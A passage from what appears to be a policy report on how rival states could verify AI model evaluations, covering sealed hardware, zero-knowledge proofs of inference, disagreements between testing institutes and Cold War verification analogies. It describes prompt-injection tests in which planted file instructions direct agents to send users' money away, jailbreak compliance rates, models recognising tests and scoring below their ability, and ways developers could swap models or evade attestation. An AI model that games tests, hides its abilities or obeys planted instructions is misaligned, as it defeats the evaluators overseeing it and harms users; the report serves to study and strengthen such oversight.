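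3. The enclave recalculates both fingerprints, asks the questions, marks the answers and releases one score. The chip signs the score together with the fingerprints, so the developer can't alter the score or attach it to another model.
4. Another institute checks the signature against the chip maker's public key, and the fingerprints against a public log. It needs neither the weights nor the questions, and an ordinary laptop is enough.

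Releasing only one score also protects the model. A score out of 500 has 501 possible values, or about nine bits of information, so a dishonest evaluator could use it to leak almost nothing about the weights. The information barriers designed for warheads rely on the same idea.

Fingerprints would also have identified which version of DeepSeek's model Fangcun tested in October 2026, since any update changes the fingerprint. But even a trivial update changes it, and the old score then no longer formally applies.

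### Running the test in sealed hardware

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's cloud service. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to four bits per parameter so that it would fit. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies.

The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. An uncompressed copy on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models, produced 202. At 1,000 tokens each, the test's 500 answers would take about three days in the enclave and 41 minutes on the GPU. The paper's summary gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure matches its price for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The paper lists prices per 100,000 tokens of $5.80 for the enclave and 12 cents for the GPU, a ratio of about 48.

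Running the test inside the enclave reduced its speed by only about 10%, since the same number of processor cores without an enclave produced 2.04 tokens a second. Most of the remaining slowdown came from running a language model on ordinary processors. The compressed model also scored 51.4% on general knowledge, against 58.9% for the copy on the GPU, so the signed score was for a noticeably weaker version of the model.

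Newer GPUs also have an enclave mode. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), researchers used such a GPU to run models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and signed the model's identity, the inputs and the output together. In 2025 Schnabl's group noted that the protection could not yet span several GPUs, which the largest models need. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer generation that also encrypts the links between GPUs.

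Evaluators have begun to use this hardware on real tests. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on other people's private data, ran a small pilot with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic, an American AI developer. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, they tested an open model as a stand-in for Anthropic's own, using a biology dataset that UK AISI hosted.

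A later pilot in 2026 used a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI, an American auditing institute, and then Singapore's AI safety institute tested it with unreleased prompts. The testers never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the answers. "Frontier-class" is generous, because Flash-Lite was the lightweight member of a 2025 model family. Google also had less to lose from a leak of Flash-Lite than from a leak of its best model. The enclaves were on Google's own cloud, so the testers put their prompts on hardware owned by the company that wasn't supposed to see them. CAISI seems very unlikely to do that on a Chinese company's cloud, whatever its chips attested.

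Enclaves can also fail through careless use. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes breaches at two companies that sell AI services running in enclaves. One company had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, the enclave worked as designed, but an attacker exploited a flaw in the software inside it. Four volunteer reviews of a third company's publicly readable code, including one by Miller, missed a weakness visible in it. An attestation accurately identifies the software, but somebody still has to establish that it is sound.

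### Proving a score with mathematics

A mathematical proof removes the need to trust a chip. It relies on the fact that a calculation can be much quicker to check than to carry out. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer multiplies the matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by B, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), and reports a product with rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). A checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 5, and calculates:

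- B times (1, 5) = (2, 16), and A times (2, 16) = (34, 70)
- the reported product times (1, 5) = (34, 70)

The results agree. If the developer had reported 13 instead of 12, the last number would have been 75, and the checker would have caught the error. For matrices with 4,000 rows and columns, the standard multiplication takes 64 billion steps and the check about 48 million. A false product can pass the check if the random numbers are unlucky, but this is extremely improbable when the checker draws them from a range of billions.

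A checker without the weights can't do this directly. Instead, the developer commits to the weights and all the intermediate results, and the proof applies related random checks to the committed values. The random numbers come from hashing the commitments, so the developer can't choose convenient ones, and anyone can check the finished proof later. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it keeps the weights secret.

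South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave the first full demonstration of test scores that an outsider can verify. (A zkSNARK is a compact zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth between prover and checker.) Their language model had only 250,000 parameters, yet proving one token of output took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and needed a 219-gigabyte file of supporting data. Each token needed its own proof, so a 100-token answer would have taken more than three days on one machine, although several machines could have divided the work.

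Proofs have since become far faster to produce. In November 2026 Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight Meta model that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the scheme, in which a provider commits to a model once and then proves that each reply came from it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about nine seconds of one GPU's time for a similar length.

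In the same month, Solberg (2026) published a system in *Sable* for models of around 30 billion parameters. The table compares four systems. The figures for zkLLM, a 2024 system, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

| System | Parameters | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | 2,781 s for one token | 0.7 MB | 2.7 s |
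| zkLLM, 2024 | 7 billion | 388 s for one run | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion | about 9 s for 1,024 tokens | 19 MB | 17 s |

The rows use different hardware, so their speeds are not directly comparable, but the overheads are large. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times the GPU effort of running the model normally, plus 39 minutes to commit to the weights. Each commitment covers about 16 million requests.

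FlashProve also proves less than its speed suggests, because by default each proof checks only one token, which Solberg explains is the model's most likely continuation of a text of up to 1,024 tokens. That is enough for a multiple-choice question with a single-letter answer. By simple arithmetic, proving 500 such answers would take about 78 minutes on one GPU and produce 9.4 gigabytes of proofs. Checking the proofs one after another would take about two hours and 20 minutes.

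In a hacking test, the model writes thousands of tokens and reacts to what a target computer sends back. Sable can prove a sequence of 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds, including how the model chose each token and when it stopped. But the proof covers only the model's side of the exchange, so a developer could feed the model false responses from the target and still obtain a valid proof of its replies. South's group foresaw a similar difficulty with programming tests, where the proof would also have to cover running the code that the model wrote. An enclave can run the target computer's software alongside the model and include both in the fingerprint, so it is more practical for hacking tests at present.

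The model covered by a proof may also differ from the original. AI chips normally round their calculations in ways that depend on how the operator groups requests, so the same prompt can give different results on different runs. FlashProve and Sable avoid this by proving the calculations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, Solberg found that the whole-number version chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. If the differences were independent, only about 5% of 20-token passages would match throughout. Test scores changed less, staying within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a knowledge test and an arithmetic test given to two newer Qwen models.

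Two other projects try to reduce the burden. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proves responses from a model running normally, but needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The lightweight scheme from the paper that supplied the zkLLM figures commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the calculations along one path through the network. The checker finishes in about 12 milliseconds, but a single check could miss tampering elsewhere in the network.

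A foreign institute with its own GPUs has little need for a proof of an open-weight model's test result, because it can rerun the test for about a fiftieth of what the proof would cost. A proof is more useful when many people want to check the same result or when the checker has no GPUs.

### Whose chips and whose keys

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the company that put the signing key in the chip. In the trials described here, those companies were Amazon, Intel and NVIDIA, all of them American. An official in Beijing would have to believe that none of them had given the US government a key, or a way of making a modified chip look genuine. Officials in Washington would have the same worry about an enclave on a Chinese chip.

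Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers, so that each reader can rely on whichever attestation they trust. If an American and a Chinese chip both signed the same score, a forger would have to compromise both. But both enclaves would need the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions, so either maker's hardware could leak them. A developer might accept that risk for an old model, but probably not for its best one.

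The party that owns the building also has physical access to the hardware. Schnabl's group expects encrypted memory to defeat even physical attacks, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes enclaves as protection mainly against software attacks. Cloud companies and chip makers sell enclaves together, and customers rely on the cloud company to keep intruders away from the machine. A government that wanted to cheat could give its engineers months to attack the hardware. Sandia's engineers protected seismometers by burying them in concrete, but a working data centre has no comparable protection.

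Mathematical proofs avoid the dispute over chips, because a Chinese institute can check an American company's proof on a Chinese computer. The institute still has to trust the checking program, but it could write its own, because Anthropic's team published FlashProve's code and specification. The team also proved the protocol's main guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Pogorelec reports the team's warning that the paper, the Lean version and the working code may not match exactly, so someone has to compare them by hand.

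Unlike FlashProve, Sable does not hide the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak a closed model, and recommends the current version for models with open weights.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

A developer could submit a cautious model for testing and offer customers a different one. Schnabl and colleagues would prevent this by running the public service in enclaves too. Each enclave would check that the weights it had loaded matched the tested fingerprint, and would sign every reply together with the test score.

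South and colleagues propose a cheaper method based on challenges. The provider answers customers immediately and keeps a record of each exchange. A customer or auditor can later pick a reply and demand proof that the tested model produced it. If the provider used another model for a fraction f of its replies, the chance that k random challenges catch at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

A 95% chance of detection takes 59 challenges for f = 5% and about 3,000 for f = 0.1%. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add only 7 to 9% to the provider's GPU costs at FlashProve's overhead. The provider must not know in advance which replies it will have to prove, and the challengers should look like ordinary customers. Otherwise the provider could reserve the tested model for the accounts of foreign institutes.

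FlashProve can't yet support this for an ordinary chat service. Such services usually pick each token partly at random, and FlashProve doesn't check that step. A reply that the provider has cut short also passes as complete. The provider would have to serve customers the whole-number version of its model, because otherwise the proof would cover a different model from the one they use.

Even if the weights match perfectly, part of the product remains unchecked. Safety filters and hidden instructions are usually separate from the weights, so two services can run the same model and differ greatly in what they will help a user do. The fingerprint also doesn't cover models that the developer never submitted. A company could test ten models in private and submit only the least dangerous one to the enclave, or keep a more dangerous one for its own staff.

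### A valid run of a poor test

South's group concede that an attested score is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". In the Cambridge prototype, for example, the model scored 51.4% on general knowledge if unreadable answers counted as wrong and 57.4% if the scorers left them out. A chip would produce a valid signature for either figure. The fingerprint identifies the scoring program used, but a reader who can't see the program doesn't know which rule it applied.

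The same is true of weak prompts, too few attempts or a model that recognises the test. A developer and a friendly evaluator could agree on 500 easy questions and obtain valid cryptographic evidence of a meaningless result. Secrecy makes such a test harder to spot. In the Gemini pilot, Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the answers, so it could not have noticed if the testers had marked a correct answer wrong. Someone both sides accept would need to read the test, or the evaluator would have to publish it after use and write a new one.

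### How mature the tools are

Reviews in 2025 found this technology promising but not ready. In an Oxford-led review, Harack and colleagues judged that states could eventually verify many kinds of AI agreement, but that checking large-scale development and use would first take substantial research. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, concluded that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible. They thought wider access, such as data centre inspections, could often replace them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of the proposed devices.

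Verifiable tests have since improved rapidly in speed and scale. Enclave tests have gone from a compressed open model on ordinary processors to a company's closed model on GPUs, and proofs now work for a model of 400 billion parameters. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research by government evaluators and OpenMined on tests in which the data, model or questions stay confidential.

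Security against a hostile state has advanced much less. The pilots with real evaluators involved American, British and Singaporean institutions, which had little reason to attack each other's equipment. Anthropic describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress". *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview of tools for checking AI computing under a treaty, said on 1 December that the tools were not ready to deploy. The writer is a self-described non-expert, but the previous month's breaches support that assessment. Commercial enclaves had failed against ordinary intruders, and a government would have far more time, money and physical access.

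## What happens when different evaluators test the same AI model

A mathematical proof can establish that a particular model produced a particular score, but another competent team could still get a different score from the same model. In autumn 2024, government institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore gave one open-weight model the same school arithmetic problems. Although none of them had any reason to cheat, their first results differed by up to 6.5 percentage points.

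They were running a pilot for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met that November. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network's exercises are useful evidence because the participants wanted to agree and could investigate when they didn't.

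### Three institutes and one model

The institutes in the pilot tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, and their technical staff met every week (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The table gives their scores in per cent.

| Test | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems, first results | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
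| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

For the arithmetic test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight. To find out why their scores differed, the teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how each scoring program picked the final answer out of the model's text and to the limit on how much text the model could write. If the limit cuts the model off mid-reasoning, the program finds no answer and marks the question wrong.

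In Singapore's first count, the model got 10.1% of the problems wrong, nearly three times the American figure of 3.6%. The American team had reported a margin of 0.5 percentage points either way, and the British team 0.6. Those margins are roughly the standard error from chance alone on a test of about 1,300 questions. They don't allow for a fault in the scoring program, just as averaging more seismic stations could not correct a wrong figure for the rock under Kazakhstan.

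The agreement after debugging is good evidence that the teams found a real fault, but it makes the final scores look slightly more reliable than they are, because people look hardest for mistakes in the score that stands out. If all three teams had made the same mistake, they would have had no reason to look for it.

The teams deliberately used different prompts for reading comprehension. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. No team had made an error, but the American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one.

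The scoring rule helps explain how instructions can matter so much. The F1 score combines precision P, the share of the words in the model's answer that belong to the correct answer, with recall R, the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer has four words and the model gives those four plus four extra ones, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and the F1 score is 0.67. An instruction to answer briefly could raise the F1 score to 1, though the model itself would be unchanged.

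### When the markers disagree

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) introduces the network's next exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, in which participants put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages. Later in 2025, members tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the results in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. The United States did not take part.

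One half of that exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Evaluators tested two unnamed models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, giving them simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the model had to read contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The larger, closed model behaved safely in 33 to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller, open-weight model did so in 14 to 35%.

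These figures come from a single run. With 156 tasks, a score near 46% has a 95% margin of error of about eight points either way, so many of the differences between languages may be due to chance.

Marking was a bigger problem. Two other AI models and people who knew the language marked every result. One AI judge disagreed with the human markers on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the people. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask the user a question, human markers failed it for starting, while some AI judges passed it because it had not finished.

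Suppose human markers find that an agent behaved safely in 46% of tasks, and an automated judge disagrees with them on a quarter of all tasks. The judge's figure will be 71% if it is more lenient in every disagreement, but 46% if the disagreements cancel out, even though it is still wrong about a quarter of the tasks. In Mandarin Chinese, unusually, both judges were stricter than the human markers. An institute that used automated judges to compare a model's safety in English and Mandarin could therefore have found a gap that came mostly from the judge.

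The human markers also disagreed with each other. They weren't sure whether an agent should remove a patient's name before sending personal data to a doctor, and some were more willing than others to mark a result as impossible to assess. In the report, the Canadian contributors put the closed model's overall pass rate in English at 57.1% and the French contributors put it at 60%, perhaps because they treated unassessable tasks differently.

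A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent, and a test that records only "safe" or "unsafe" would not show the difference. Both models resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English, but they also failed more often to operate the tools. The Canadian team concluded that the models were probably less able to follow the planted instructions in Farsi, rather than more cautious, and expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they improved.

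Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed up by jointly testing agents for data leaks during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. They too warned that automatic and human marking may disagree because people read a task and its context differently.

### What moves a hacking score

The other half of the agent exercise measured how much a score depends on the tester's choices. Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran two open-weight models, called E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. Intercode has 79 puzzles, and Cybench has 40 harder, professional-level ones. The agents normally made ten attempts at each puzzle, and the testers changed one setting at a time.

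| Setting | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Intercode, standard prompt | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| Intercode, with extra reasoning instructions | 62.0% | 55.6% |
| Intercode, with step-by-step reasoning and an example | 62.8% | 50.8% |
| Cybench, standard prompt | 10.5% | 8.2% |

The choice of puzzles mattered far more than anything else. Prompts meant to help the models reason lowered their scores by one to six points, but a statistical analysis that allowed for differences between tasks found that prompts had no significant effect. Raising the limit on how much text a model could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Model E reached its token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but mostly by repeating itself. More capable models may make better use of a higher limit, so a low one could lead evaluators to underestimate them.

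Temperature, a setting for how randomly a model chooses its words, had a large effect on only one of the models. When testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's hardly changed. The report's closing list of findings swaps the two models. Readers can catch this error because the report includes the detailed results, which a short public summary from a rival would leave out.

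Removing one of the agents' tools slightly reduced their success. They worked around this, for example by running Python through the command line, but used far more tokens. On Intercode, losing the Python tool multiplied token use by 13 for Model E and by 120 for Model F. A tester with a low token limit would have cut many of those attempts short.

Faults in the test itself were harder to notice. One puzzle's instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle needed a file from the internet that the test computer couldn't reach. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's.

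If every affected attempt would otherwise have succeeded, Model F's score on Intercode would rise from 56.5% to about 74% and Model E's from 67.5% to about 72%, putting Model F ahead. This assumption is extreme, because many of those attempts would have failed anyway, but it shows that the test computers could have caused a modest lead on this test.

Evaluators can also report very different success rates from the same attempts. On 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A model that solves a puzzle on 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, so one institute could report 30% and another 97% from identical logs. The lower figure measures the model's reliability, but the higher one may matter more to someone defending a network, since an attacker can often try again.

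### The network's rules for testers

In July 2026 the network published its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for independent evaluators who run automatically marked tests. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the guidance as a way to make results easier to compare. The guidance recommends that evaluators always mark different models' answers in the same way, but lets them use different prompts when they want to find out what each model can do at its best, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do.

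Moonshot's engineers might ask whether Western testers tried as hard with Kimi K3 as with American models. A record of which settings the testers tried on each model, and why they settled on the final ones, would answer that better than identical prompts, which would not prove equal effort. The guidance tells evaluators to keep such a record.

A tester who keeps adjusting the prompt until the score rises may end up with a prompt that happens to suit those particular questions. The guidance therefore suggests, as a rule of thumb, that evaluators refine prompts on 70 to 80% of the questions and use the remaining 20 to 30% only for the final score. This split doesn't work well for small tests. The exploit test in the Kimi K3 assessment has 41 tasks, so a final set would contain only 8 to 12, and each task would be worth about 8 to 12 points.

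Two evaluators may also be running slightly different models without knowing it. Companies that host a model sometimes compress it or limit how much text it can process, and an institute that runs the model itself may set it up wrongly. The guidance recommends a quick comparison with the developer's published scores, followed by an investigation if the results differ widely. CAISI did something similar when it reproduced DeepSeek's score on a science test. This is a sensible way to detect such problems, but it is awkward when the developer's score is itself in doubt, because an evaluator who adjusts the set-up until the scores match has not tested the developer's claim.

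### American tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models, concluding that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow planted malicious instructions. In tests of jailbreaking (using tricks to get round a model's safety training), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

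A gap between 94% and 8% is much larger than any that differences in prompts or marking produced in the joint exercises, so such differences are very unlikely to explain it. It is less clear what the gap measures, because companies that sell access to a closed model often put filters around it, while a downloaded model runs without any filters that its developer uses online. A comparison between the two can therefore mix the model's own behaviour with the effect of the filters. That may be fair for a business choosing a product, but it is a poor guide to how well each company trained its model.

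The figure for party narratives depends on what the evaluator counts as one, and officials in Beijing would be unlikely to accept an American agency's list. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and in its announcement it treats the spread of Chinese models as a possible risk to national security. That gives a Chinese reader reason to ask for the logs, though it doesn't make CAISI's measurements wrong.

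CAISI has since tested newer Chinese models against older ones. It judged Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, to be the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Comparisons over time by a single evaluator avoid many of the differences between institutes.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot released the weights. They could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. On the exploit test, Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%, against 76.2% for the best American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, South China Morning Post). GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%.

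The two institutes also placed Kimi K3 on a common scale that combines results from different tests, so that models can be compared even if they took different ones. An extra 400 points on the scale means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half the tasks, a model 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 1 and solve about 91%. Kimi K3's position is based on the exploit test alone, so its margin of error is wider than the other models'.

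In the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so six and seven times. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would still produce results as far apart as one and six about 6% of the time, and one and seven about 2% of the time. The average number of steps and the exploit test greatly strengthen the evidence that Kimi K3 is less capable than those two models. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the results are a better measure of the models' relative skill than of what they could do to a well-run company.

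### Open weights and closed doors

Foreign evaluators can test an open-weight model without its developer's help and without revealing their questions. UK AISI had tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro this way and planned to do the same with Kimi K3 once its weights were public. Moonshot could also run any public test, as could a third country that neither side controls.

Chinese institutes have a harder time testing American models. Shanghai AI Lab has run the same tests on models from both countries, but the strongest American models are closed, and ordinary customers can only use them with safeguards on. If a model refuses to attempt a hacking task, the institute learns that the safeguard worked but not what the model could have done, so the institute's score for the model's hacking ability will be too low.

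American officials can examine many of the best Chinese models closely, while Chinese officials mostly have to rely on what American companies and institutes report about American models. Unreleased models are even harder for outsiders to examine. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, by the US AISI (CAISI's predecessor) and the UK AISI, was based on a limited period of access before the model's release in December 2024. Both institutes depended on OpenAI for that access, and an institute without such an arrangement could not have repeated the work before release.

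### Competitors testing each other

In the summer of 2025, rivals OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave each other access to their models for testing and published the results. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude models on jailbreaking, scheming, inventing facts, and following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones. Claude generally did well on conflicting instructions. In the test for invented facts, it often declined to answer when it might be wrong.

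Whether a model that leaves many questions unanswered scores well depends on the scoring rule. If one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, while another answers 95 and gets 35 wrong, their error rates over all the questions are 10% and 35%. Over only the questions they answered, the rates are nearly equal, at 33% and 37%. The cautious model also leaves 70 questions unanswered, which its users may find a serious fault. Two competitors could each prefer the rule that favours its own product without lying.

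Commercial rivalry evidently didn't prevent the exercise. Earlier in the same month, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new models. But the companies had agreed to the tests, worked under the same country's laws and could each withdraw at any time, so they had much less to fear from each other than two hostile governments would.

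### Models that recognise a test

Two evaluators can also agree because the model behaved unusually well for both. The network's guidance warns that a model may change its behaviour when something in the prompt suggests a test. Some models mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test, and evaluators can report this. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to measure that.

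Early signs appeared in the 2025 agent exercise. One agent produced a false identity on request and added a warning to use "such simulations" responsibly. Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases in English for one model and five for the other, and blamed many of them on unrealistic tools.

Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports a research laboratory's finding that Chinese models have since gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Such awareness makes a clean safety result harder to interpret, whichever country's institute obtained it, though it doesn't prove that the model behaved better because it suspected a test.

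A model may also score below its ability. In its guidance, NAAIMES warns that an overall score may not reveal subtle refusals, and advises evaluators to read the transcripts, especially those of failed attempts. A foreign reader who has only the published score can't do this.

Repeating a test elsewhere does little to solve either problem. Evaluators are more likely to notice these problems if their tests look very different from each other, or if they can compare the results with records of the model's ordinary use.

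### Reading a report that nobody has repeated

Friendly institutes that met every week got scores 6.5 points apart because of a scoring fault, and 9.4 points apart because of their prompts. A report from an unfamiliar evaluator that no one has replicated could easily be off by as much. If a laboratory sets its danger threshold at 50% and reports that a model scored 45%, a foreign official should treat the model as possibly above the threshold. A score of 5% would be much more reassuring, provided the test could detect the ability at all.

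Comparisons within one report are usually more reliable than its absolute scores. Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 is no larger than the gaps between the friendly institutes' scores, but the same team tested both models, so many of its errors would have affected them equally. For the same reason, seismologists in Norway could rank Soviet explosions accurately long before they knew any of the yields. The errors don't cancel if the prompts suit one model better, which is most likely when the evaluators know their own country's models best.

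A reported success is stronger evidence than a reported failure. One complete log of a model breaking into a network shows that it can do so under those conditions, unless it cheated, for instance by finding the solution online or in a file the testers left behind. A failure may only reflect a poor prompt, a tight budget or a broken test computer.

The joint exercises don't show how far an American and a Chinese institute would differ on the same model, because no Chinese institute took part. They also used open or commercially available models and mostly public tests, and everyone shared their records. Singapore's first arithmetic score looked as sound as the others until the three teams read each other's code and logs. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends publishing the method, the exact model configuration and the likely sources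 of error, while withholding details that could help someone cause harm. For a test of hacking or biological weapons capabilities, the withheld details may include the logs another team would need to find a mistake.

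## Which mechanisms could carry over to AI evaluation

A Chinese and an American institute could fairly easily measure how far their tests disagree by downloading the same open-weight models, testing them and comparing the scores. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when they exchanged the yields of past nuclear tests. AI institutes would have an advantage because they can test identical copies of a model, whereas a nuclear device can be detonated only once.

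Other Cold War methods are harder to transfer. The table compares six of them by the feature that made each one work.

| Method | What made it work | Does AI evaluation have this? | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote measurement | Explosions shake the ground in other countries | Only for models that outsiders can download or use | Foreign tests of open-weight models |
| Exchanged calibration data | Foreign stations had already recorded the explosions whose yields the host disclosed | Yes, for open-weight models | Reference models that both sides test |
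| Joint experiments | Both sides measured the same explosion | Yes, but the methods can help a rival | Joint tests of one model |
| Inspected declarations | Missiles are countable and hard to duplicate | For chips, but not for models | Registers of models and hardware |
| Shared raw data | Every signatory could keep recordings, which reveal little about bomb design | Logs are easy to copy, but some contain working attacks | Archives of test logs |
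| Authenticated instruments | The host could read the data but not forge them | Partly, in prototypes | Enclaves and mathematical proofs |

### Measuring a model from abroad

The United States could estimate the yields of Soviet nuclear tests without Soviet consent because it could record the seismic waves in other countries. A model running in a closed data centre produces no such signal. A foreign government may be able to test it through the developer's public service, but the developer can block the account. If a company keeps a model for its own staff, outsiders may not know that it exists.

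Testing a downloaded open-weight model comes closest to remote measurement, with the advantage that analysts can repeat the test as often as they like. But it depends on the developer publishing the weights, which a Chinese company can stop doing at any time. The Soviet government had no such control over seismic waves crossing its border. If a company stopped publishing, CAISI would have as much trouble testing its next model as Chinese institutes have testing closed American ones.

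Public information can fill a few of the gaps. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess states' nuclear programmes. One IAEA tool is a database that collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility, and analysts correct the tags and discard irrelevant items. An AI version could track model releases, patents and chip shipments. Krawec rates it as highly feasible because researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

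Such a database would help most with checking whether companies' disclosures are complete. It could expose models that companies had released without publishing any safety tests, as SemiAnalysis did for Chinese firms. It could not establish whether a published score was right, and it would contain little about unreleased models.

### Calibrating two institutes with reference models

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an American and a Chinese institute each run their own hacking test on the same three open-weight models. These are reference models, fixed models that several evaluators test so that they can compare their scores. The institutes repeat the tests enough times that chance has little effect on the scores, which are percentages of tasks solved.

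| Model | American score | Chinese score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model 1 | 22 | 15 | 7 |
| Reference model 2 | 41 | 32 | 9 |
| Reference model 3 | 58 | 50 | 8 |
| New closed Chinese model | No access | 44 | Unknown |

The American scores are 8 points higher on average, perhaps because the Chinese tasks are harder. The Chinese institute then reports that a new closed model scored 44%. Suppose American officials regard a model as dangerous if it scores at least 50% on their own test. The reported score is below that threshold, but after adding 8 points, their best estimate of the model's score on the American test is 52%, which is above it.

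The three differences have a standard deviation of 1 point. If they follow the usual bell curve, the 95% margin of error for one more model is

4.3 × 1 × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ 5 points

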